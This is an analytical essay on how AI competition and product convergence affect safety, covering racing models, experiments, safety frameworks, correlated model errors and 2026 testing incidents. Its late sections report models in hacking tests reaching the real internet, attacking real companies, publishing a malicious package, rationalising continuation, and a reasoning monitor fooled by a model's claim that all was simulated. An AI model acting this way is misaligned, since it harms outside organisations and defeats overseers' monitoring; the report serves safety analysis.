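| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Each added team raises the risk, and more information usually does too. A team that knows it is weak also knows it must take risks to win. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level according to its lead over the runner-up. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. The runner-up could draw level only by dropping every precaution, which would make its own AI certain to cause a disaster, so it gains nothing by trying.

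Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. With three teams and e = 0.5, the risks in the middle row fall to 0%, 25% and 32%. More teams don't always increase the risk, and can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

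The effect of information also depends on how the race works. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when two firms adjust their speed over time, hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.

*Racing to the Precipice* deals with severe harm, because a disaster in its model leaves every team with a payoff of zero. The model has no customers who might leave a careless seller, and its race ends when one team builds the first AI, whereas makers of office agents release new versions every few months. It is also hard to count the teams in the office-agent market. Microsoft built Copilot Cowork on Anthropic's technology, which added a competitor for customers but not another team training a more capable model. A crowded market for agents could put pressure on release testing even if only a few developers were racing to build better models.

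### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race to build better AI, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest.

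A lab that does its research faster finishes sooner but has less time to learn how to make each new model safe. One lab wins a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a lab's odds. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with one in three if all three finish together. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of every lab.

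A lab will accept another month's delay if the delay makes the period sufficiently less dangerous. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. For labs that race, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less a lab values a payoff that comes a month later. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

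With three labs, r is 0.25% a month. Each lab bears only a third of the loss from the danger it adds, so delay has to reduce the danger three times as much to seem worthwhile, which raises the hurdle to 0.75%. The contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, bringing the hurdle to about 8.3%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, they all wait together, so none falls behind. They also count the whole danger, so the hurdle is only 0.25%.

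| Case | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

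Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe for three racing labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are inputs to the model, not findings. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The 69 months under a common rule is a result, but both it and the 6% risk depend on these assumptions. A milder rule that delayed the end by at most 12 months would lower the risk only to 47%.

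Given those inputs, impatience and shared danger can't explain such fast research by themselves. At that speed, another month's delay would reduce cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points, and labs that weren't competing would slow down for any reduction above 0.75 points. The prize must explain the extra speed, because it is the only other incentive in this model.

That conclusion weakens if the danger is smaller. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, and racing adds 21 percentage points to the risk compared with a common rule, instead of 69. If the chance is below about 11.8%, labs would put more than half their computing power into capability research even without a contest, because delay would reduce the risk so little. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10% for catastrophe in general, though the chance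 during a full-speed race should be higher.

The share of the added risk attributed to the contest also depends on which cause is removed first. In the 75% case, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs first have to count all the danger they add, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other, since a lab that bears only a third of the loss will accept more danger for the same improvement in its odds of winning.

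More safety research helps less than one might expect when labs are racing. If every lab has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs also raise capability research to the remaining 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% for the same safety share under a common rule. Restraint by one lab also achieves fairly little. If one lab cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%.

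According to one result, if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Building similar office agents doesn't have this effect, because copying a feature doesn't reveal how the developer trained the model behind it.

Like *Racing to the Precipice*, Gan's model covers severe harm, not failures such as deleted files. The labs' payoffs also exclude customer revenue, so selling a popular office agent matters only if it is part of the final prize. If each lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, adding labs has a less certain effect on each lab's speed. Each may slow down as more join, although total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

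### A race between paid players

These models assume that competitors calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they play such a race for money. The experiment is based on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where careful development is slower and more expensive, and a developer becomes more likely to suffer a setback each time it skips precautions.

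Pairs of strangers recruited online acted as competing companies. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe also earned 2.4 points that round if the opponent chose Safe and 2 if the opponent chose Unsafe, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone farther won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

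A player who won or tied the race risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Even with the 90% maximum, choosing Unsafe once could earn more than always playing Safe. In a nine-round game against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who does the same earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once wins the race and earns about 99 points on average, despite a 10% risk of losing everything. Choosing Unsafe in every round earns about 12 on average.

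The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

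The researchers added the 10% condition later, after players had behaved differently from the original model's predictions. The Unsafe share in that condition was 64%, a statistically significant difference from the other two groups. This suggests players didn't ignore risk altogether, but the researchers hadn't originally planned the comparison.

After finding no support for either planned hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one regression, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

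The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern did not hold after a player had just chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered type of regression, the effects of the opponent's move and of race position both narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level.

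This pattern is exploratory, so it can suggest a hypothesis, but testing that hypothesis requires a new experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the pattern also can't separate a response to the opponent from everything else that happened earlier in the game. Their simulation of four simple strategies roughly reproduces the behaviour, but they designed it after seeing the data and adjusted it to fit.

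Even a successful replication would be limited evidence about firms. The participants decided alone, in a few minutes, for a bonus of at most £5. A company deciding whether to release an agent has staff who may object, and it could lose customers or face a lawsuit months later. The game can show that some people copy a rival's risk-taking when the rules reward speed, but not how often companies do so or whether any developer has shortened its testing because of a competitor.

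Every player also had a rival, so the experiment didn't compare behavior with and without competition. A direct test would have some people play the same game alone, for a prize that didn't depend on anyone else's progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which cites this research, cautions that competition doesn't always reduce safety and that claims about its effects need evidence from the setting in question.

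The experiment also leaves out harm to others. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, much as a product failure can drive away a firm's customers. A test of the argument about severe harms would need an Unsafe choice to put a third person's money at risk.

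## The case that rivalry over one product strengthens safeguards

Unlike the competitors in the races described so far, a company that sells an office agent can lose customers by being careless. People who expect competition to strengthen safeguards argue that buyers will leave a seller whose agent fails, and that similar products make it easier to see which seller is more careful. They also expect a safeguard that works for one firm to become standard at the others.

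### Buyers who can leave

A company whose invoice-handling agent pays the wrong supplier can switch to another agent if several firms sell close substitutes. If only one firm sells such an agent, the company must put up with the mistake or go back to doing the work by hand. In the earlier example of two firms deciding whether to test for another month, testing was worthwhile only if a failure would cost the firm more than 600. If a failure costs 400 when a third of the customers leave, it costs 800 when two-thirds leave, and the firm will test. Similar products can therefore raise the cost of a failure as well as the reward for shipping first.

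Some corporate buyers seem to care about safety. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) reports that, according to a partnerships manager at Salesforce, customers in finance and health care pushed the company towards Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. But Kahn also reports that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did better at tasks such as programming, and that Microsoft chose it for spreadsheets and slides for the same reason. An agent that follows instructions and rarely invents facts is both safer and more useful, so its sales don't show how much buyers would pay for safety alone.

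### What a reputation has to be worth

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to make a firm maintain quality. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but they discover it afterwards and all other buyers learn of it. A firm that secretly lowers its quality saves money once and then loses all its customers. Maintaining quality is therefore more profitable only if the present value of the firm's expected future profit exceeds that one-time saving.

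Suppose a firm spends 6 per customer each year on testing that customers can't see. At an interest rate of 10%, a profit of 0.6 a year, starting next year and continuing for ever, is worth 6 today, so the firm will keep testing if it earns more than 0.6 per customer per year. If it only covers its costs, it has no future profit to lose and will skip the tests. Klein and Leffler concluded that buyers have to pay a premium for reliable quality and should distrust a price too low to include one.

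Their buyers always find out. If skipping testing for a year had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the firm, the firm would need to earn 6 per customer, ten times as much. The threat is even weaker for severe harms, since the victims may not be customers.

Under Klein and Leffler's condition, the argument about buyers also contains a conflict. Close substitutes make it easier for customers to leave, but can also lower prices, as in d'Aspremont and colleagues' model, which leaves each firm less profit to protect. Kahn saw the same possibility for AI models. Most companies were still willing to pay more for slightly better accuracy, but that could change as the models' performance became more similar.

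### Products that can take the same test

Safeguards are easier to compare between products that do the same job than between, say, a coding tool and a word processor. If two agents both turn receipts into expense reports, a tester can hide the same instruction in the same folder and count how often each agent follows it. Buyers could then ask the firm with the worse result to explain it, or require a minimum result in the contract.

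Developers already publish some figures of this kind. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) charted them for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The share of prompt injections that succeeded within ten attempts fell slightly over that period but remained at about half. Competition on a visible number could have caused the decline, but developers might also have fixed such an obvious fault without any rivals.

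Tests for severe harms are harder to compare. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety framework, it wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can no longer use these tests to argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that it is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a developer can't tell whether its own model has crossed a danger threshold, customers have very little evidence for judging which of two models is safer.

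### One model behind several sellers

Many office agents run on another company's model, and both companies can spend money on making the product safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this arrangement with one provider and several competing firms that build on its model. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The model has four stages:

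1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, measured by the number of examples it collects for safety training.
2. The provider bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model. The better its bargaining position, the more of the deal's value it keeps.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and consumer demand determines the prices.

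Tsoy solves the stages in reverse order, because each player looks ahead to how the others will respond. An accident costs the firm that sold the product, through lost reputation or fines. The provider pays none of this directly, but it can charge a higher fee for a safer model. Before the fee, a firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, while b is the extra cost that safety training can reduce, and β sets how quickly more data reduces it. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps a particular firm less than the firm's own data does. If ρ is 0.5, then 100 examples from the provider help as much as 10 from the firm.

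The last stage brings in product similarity, γ, which runs from near 0 for unrelated products to near 1 for almost perfect substitutes. With two firms, a firm with cost c (now including any fee per unit) and a rival with cost d sells

q = (2 − γ − 2c + γd)/((2 − γ)(2 + γ))

and earns q², if the market size is 1 and there is no flat fee. Suppose both firms start with a cost of 0.5, and safety work then cuts one firm's cost to 0.4. The figures below are arithmetic on Tsoy's Lemma 4.1, and the paper doesn't give them.

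| Similarity, γ | Firm's profit before the cut | Firm's profit after the cut | Firm's gain | Rival's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0517 | 0.0772 | 0.0255 | 0.0023 |
| 0.9 | 0.0297 | 0.0553 | 0.0256 | 0.0089 |

The cut raises the firm's profit by about 0.0255 whether the products are quite different or nearly the same. That is a 49% increase in the first case and an 86% increase in the second, because profits start lower when the products are similar. A firm deciding whether to spend 0.02 on this safety work would therefore make the same decision in both cases. The source of the gain does change, as the rival's loss equals 9% of it when the products are different and about a third when they are similar.

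### Whether similarity raises investment

A firm profits from business it takes from a rival, but the industry as a whole does not. Competing firms therefore invest more in safety than the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit. With two firms and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that they aim for 5% more safety data than that amount at γ = 0.2, and 35% more at γ = 0.9.

This is a low benchmark because it is the investment that a cartel interested only in profit would choose. Tsoy also calculates the investment that would be best for firms and consumers together. Two competing firms always aim for less than that, and three firms aim for more only if γ is above about 0.78. Even this higher benchmark leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

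Investment can fall or rise as products become more alike. Similarity lowers prices and profits, so a saving on each unit is worth less to the firm. But it also helps a firm with lower costs take business from its rival, which makes the saving worth more. In Tsoy's theorem, the first effect is stronger at low values of γ and the second at high values.

Under the formulas, the turning point for two firms is γ = 2/3. At that point, a small cost cut is worth 16% less than when the products are unrelated, and its value recovers less than a third of that loss as the products become identical. Two firms with identical products would therefore invest less in safety than two firms with unrelated ones. With ten firms, investment keeps falling until γ reaches about 0.9. So the model gives little support to the claim that convergence itself makes firms spend more on safety.

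The provider's safety work helps every firm, so it is worth more when there are more firms, but the provider receives only part of that value through its fees. Suppose the fees are flat subscriptions, the provider keeps half the value of each deal, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms are adding safety training of their own, the provider invests only a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms fill the gap with their own data, so the products end up just as safe, but at a higher cost. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each bargains alone. Charging by the amount of text the model processes lowers the provider's investment further, and the drop grows as the firms' products become more alike.

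Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk, so its results concern product failures and smaller kinds of misuse. It also has only one provider. Tsoy argues in an appendix that adding more would lower the fees without changing the investment in safety, as long as switching between them is costly. A bigger difference from the office-agent market is that Tsoy's provider doesn't sell a product of its own, whereas Anthropic both supplies Microsoft and competes with it. Every accident in the model also costs the seller money, which assumes that customers or regulators punish failures, so the results aren't evidence that they do.

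### Anthropic's race to the top

Safeguards could also spread because firms copy one another, whether or not customers ask for them. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". When it published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it hoped other developers would adopt similar policies, which could then become voluntary standards or shape new laws. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive encouraged companies and countries to build on each other's ideas.

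If one developer adds a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons and keeps its customers, it becomes hard to believe a rival that says such a filter would make its own product too slow or expensive. The rival's staff can ask why it doesn't do the same, and a regulator can require the filter knowing that it works. Anthropic says that in May 2025 it introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs".

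The same reasoning applies to published promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that when one company commits to a measure, others can no longer easily call it impractical. It also cites research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluations, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Employees and regulators may care about severe harms even when customers don't, so this pressure could lead companies to address those harms.

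In February 2026 Anthropic assessed how well its plan had worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and some companies had added filters for bioweapon questions. California, New York and the European Union had started to require developers to publish frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped that models reaching danger thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but this mostly hadn't happened. It added that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

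A company has an interest in believing that others followed its example. Anthropic published first, but that doesn't prove the others were responding to it.

### Twelve frameworks

Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks by November 2025, after the number had more than doubled during the year. Competition is only one possible reason for the increase. Another is a promise made at the AI Seoul Summit, a 2024 meeting of governments and companies. The 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues evaluated had all promised there to publish a framework. Six others that made the promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not kept it. Alibaba had neither made the promise nor published a framework, despite having many rivals.

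These frameworks also appeared before most of the office agents, so rivalry over those products can't explain their spread. Any competitive pressure behind the frameworks came from the wider contest between AI developers.

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% for its May 2025 version, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of experience, so they are weak evidence about copying. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion. That is three times the median, so most companies had left much of their rivals' best work uncopied.

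| Commitment | Scores among the 12 companies |
|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model | Ten scored at least 50% |
| A schedule for testing models | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90%; seven scored 10% or less |
| An executive responsible for risk | Anthropic 75%; eight scored 0% |
| A risk committee of senior managers | G42 90%; nobody else scored above 25% |
| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | Nobody scored above 10% |

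Almost all the companies had rules for approving a release, but few had copied the roles and committees that would apply them, although companies in other industries have long used risk committees. G42's score warrants some caution because SaferAI, which carried out the evaluation, had helped write G42's framework.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring commitment came from a company outside the top five. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading AI developers could learn from these companies, but also that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Firms can also follow each other in weakening their commitments. Anthropic's framework had always allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post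 from inside the company.

### Copied documents and copied practice

A company can copy a framework without doing the work it describes. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a document reporting them. A careful company may also write little down. The researchers' scores measure what companies commit to on paper, so they can't show whether testing or monitoring improved.

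Some evidence suggests that practice spread as well. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The companies said they had tightened security, restricted what the released models would do and monitored use in real time. These measures address a severe harm, and ordinary office customers had little reason to ask for them.

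This is the best support for a race to the top, but it relies on three companies' accounts of their own work. The companies may also have reached similar test results at about the same time and responded independently. Crediting Anthropic's example would require evidence, such as internal records of each company's decision, that OpenAI or Google DeepMind would otherwise have released its models with weaker protection.

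## The case that sameness is itself a risk

Products that share a component, a supplier or a design assumption can all fail at once, even if every firm tests carefully. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Firms that sell the same product often buy the same parts, so convergence could make such failures more likely. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork uses Anthropic's model and harness, and the AI Agent Index, a survey of agents on the market, found that nearly all of them rely on three model families.

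### Ten products and one flaw

Suppose ten office agents each have a 5% chance of a serious flaw in any year. If every firm builds its own parts and the flaws are independent, the chance that none of the ten has a serious flaw in a given year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one does. All ten would have serious flaws in the same year about once in ten trillion years.

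Now suppose the flaw can occur only in a component that all ten agents share. In 95% of years nothing goes wrong, and in the other 5% every agent fails.

| | Independent flaws | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent fails | 40% | 5% |
| All ten fail | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm, if harm rises with the square of the failures | 0.73 | 5 |

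Sharing the component doesn't change the expected number of failures. It increases the expected harm only if ten failures at once do more than ten times the harm of one. Many product failures don't compound in this way. If ten agents each delete a folder, ten folders are lost whether or not it happens in the same week.

Other harms grow faster than the number of failures. If rival agents share a fault, a company whose agent breaks can't switch to one that works, and an attacker who can get into every office agent at once could cause severe harm. If one failure does 1 unit of harm and ten do 100, as the last row of the table assumes, the shared component is about seven times as harmful.

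Most products combine shared parts with parts their developers built themselves. Suppose ten agents each have a 1% risk of failure from a part they all share and about a 4% risk from their own parts. The chance that at least one fails is about 34%, close to the figure for independent flaws. But the chance that all ten fail is 1%, almost all of it from the shared part. A firm that replaces most of its shared components may therefore still fail at the same time as everyone else.

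### Two firms and one ranking

Sharing a component can do damage even when the component never breaks and is better than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, shows this for employers in an algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

Here is a small version with invented numbers. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is strong. The firms choose in random order, each taking the highest remaining name on its own list. A firm's own interviewer ranks the strong applicant first 60% of the time, and a commercial algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either gets it wrong, the strong applicant is equally likely to be ranked second or last.

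The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant:

| | Rival uses its own interviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own interviewer | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms buy it. Yet each firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant then falls to 42.5%, from 44% with its own interviewers, and the chance that either firm hires that applicant falls from 88% to 85%. This is because the second firm can correct the first firm's mistake when they use separate interviewers, but when they share one list, both miss the strong applicant whenever the algorithm ranks that person last.

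Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this result does not depend on particular numbers. Under fairly general assumptions about ranking errors, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, leaving them jointly worse off.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice in their own interest. It finds that this loss is small and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves several other models of monoculture for later work.

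Office agents also differ from employers in that they seldom compete for the same applicant or contract. The model fits better when one agent checks another. If a company has two agents review an invoice and both misread it in the same way, the second review adds little.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Choosing agents built on different models helps a buyer avoid shared flaws only if those models fail on different things.

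*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, covering 349 and 71 models, and on a task in which 20 models rated job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time.

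Shared origins explain some of this. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But the figure was 99.9% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. If that pattern holds, the leading models, which firms most want for their agents, give the least protection against each other's errors.

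Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure adjusts for accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models similar to it. This matters for severe harms because developers use models to monitor other models, and a monitor that shares an agent's blind spots may approve actions it should block.

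*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. All 37 models got 160 of the questions wrong. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the most common wrong answer to each of these questions would have drawn about 23% of the models. Instead, its share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions, which implies an average of about 61%.

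*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported that models which failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study also tested a common remedy, taking the majority answer from several models. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the others often outvoted it.

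Weak models in the panel could have lowered the vote's accuracy, but they would have to be quite weak to do so alone. Fifteen models that were each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would reach 98% accuracy by voting.

Exam questions probably overstate the overlap, because when the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and the researchers will count a shared error. Exams also don't show how agents fail over dozens of steps, where harnesses and permissions matter too. Still, these studies suggest that the first table's column for independent flaws is optimistic, since ten firms with ten different models wouldn't have ten independent chances of failure.

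### One assumption in every coding tool

Firms can also make the same mistake without sharing any code. In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published "IDEsaster", a study of AI coding tools. He reported vulnerabilities in every tool he tested, more than 30 in all. Of these, 24 received CVE identifiers, the security industry's catalogue numbers for publicly known flaws.

Marzouk traced the flaws to one assumption. When the tools' makers added an agent to an existing editor, they treated its old features as safe because programmers had used them for years. Those features were safe enough when a person operated them, but an agent that can act by itself and is vulnerable to prompt injection changes the risk.

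This case is close to the concern about product convergence, since firms racing to add the same agent to similar editors overlooked the same thing. It also weakens the hope that one repair can protect everyone, because although all the tools shared the assumption, the flaws were in different products and each maker had to find and fix its own.

Marzouk found ways the tools could fail, mostly by leaking data or letting an attacker run commands on a programmer's machine. His results don't show how often anyone exploited the flaws. He was also looking for this kind of weakness, so finding it in every tool he tested is only weak evidence of how much else the tools had in common.

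### One tester and four developers

In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during safety tests. One company, Irregular, connects these cases. Before releasing a model, developers hire Irregular to find out how well the model can hack. The company was founded in 2023, is based in Tel Aviv and has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*.

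The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were supposed to have no internet access and were told so in their instructions, but the connection was open. When some models couldn't reach the fictional target, they searched for it online and attacked real companies.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all named Irregular in their accounts of testing incidents. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI (2026) described a misconfigured testing environment and said Irregular had told it of related incidents at other labs in the same environment. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet,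 hacked outside firm during testing*.

Google referred only to a "training partner" in its statement, but Irregular confirmed to Axios that the Gemini incidents involved the same security issues (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

Other incidents from the same months are easy to confuse with these:

| Developer | Disclosed in 2026 | Who ran the test | How models reached the internet | Source |
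|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | OpenAI | They exploited an unknown vulnerability and entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | 30 July; a fourth incident on 9 September | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Testers opened the connection on purpose | OpenAI; Anthropic |
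| Meta | 5 August | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Griffin and Metz |
| Google | 18 September | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Sabin |

Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one badly configured test is a supplier management problem, whereas four labs losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do.

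The companies' accounts differ on how much the incidents had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. That explains OpenAI's case and one of Anthropic's. But Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. In one of them, which didn't involve a coincidence of names, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. In all the cases, the connection was open, but the model was told it didn't exist.

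The number of incidents is also uncertain. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's disclosure came six weeks later. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot among logs already full of simulated attacks.

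These incidents bear on severe harms because models broke into outsiders' systems without permission, though the models kept to their assigned task and the known damage was limited. But the failure was in safety testing, not in an office agent that anyone had bought. Few companies can do this testing, so the four rival developers would probably have used the same tester even if they had sold quite different products.

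### How the models and monitors behaved

Models behaved differently with the same open connection. Google said Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on in all four runs. An internal Anthropic model stopped after deciding it had reached a real system.

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revises that view, also blaming the models for being reckless and for interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When the company reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns.

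In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. So a fault in a shared test environment can affect models differently, and some of the danger depends on what each developer has trained its model to do when the environment fails.

The models ran without the safeguards that accompany a public release. Anthropic later found that the filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the filters limiting autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's argument that everything around it was simulated.

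That monitor relied on the agent's own account of what it was doing, so it made the same mistake as the agent. Having several safeguards helps much less if they depend on the same evidence.

### When a shared part is safer

The main reply to the argument that sameness is a risk is that firms can fix a shared part once for everyone. The Irregular case supports this. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and found its first three incidents within two days. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Meta and Google also learned of their incidents from Irregular. One customer's search exposed a fault that affected at least three of its competitors, and Irregular says it had fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July.

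The same case shows how long a shared fault can last when each customer relies on somebody else to check. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, about six months before the repair. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have caught the problem by checking the internet connection beforehand or watching the logs. Sabin reports, citing an unnamed source, that Irregular and the labs hadn't fully agreed on the tests' procedures and safeguards.

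Separate systems have drawbacks too. ComplexDiscovery points out that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own environment. If four developers each built a private hacking range, all four would have to isolate theirs correctly, and a lesson learned at one might not reach the others. For ordinary software, Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that uniform systems are easier to configure safely, while variety helps more against attacks on flaws in the software itself.

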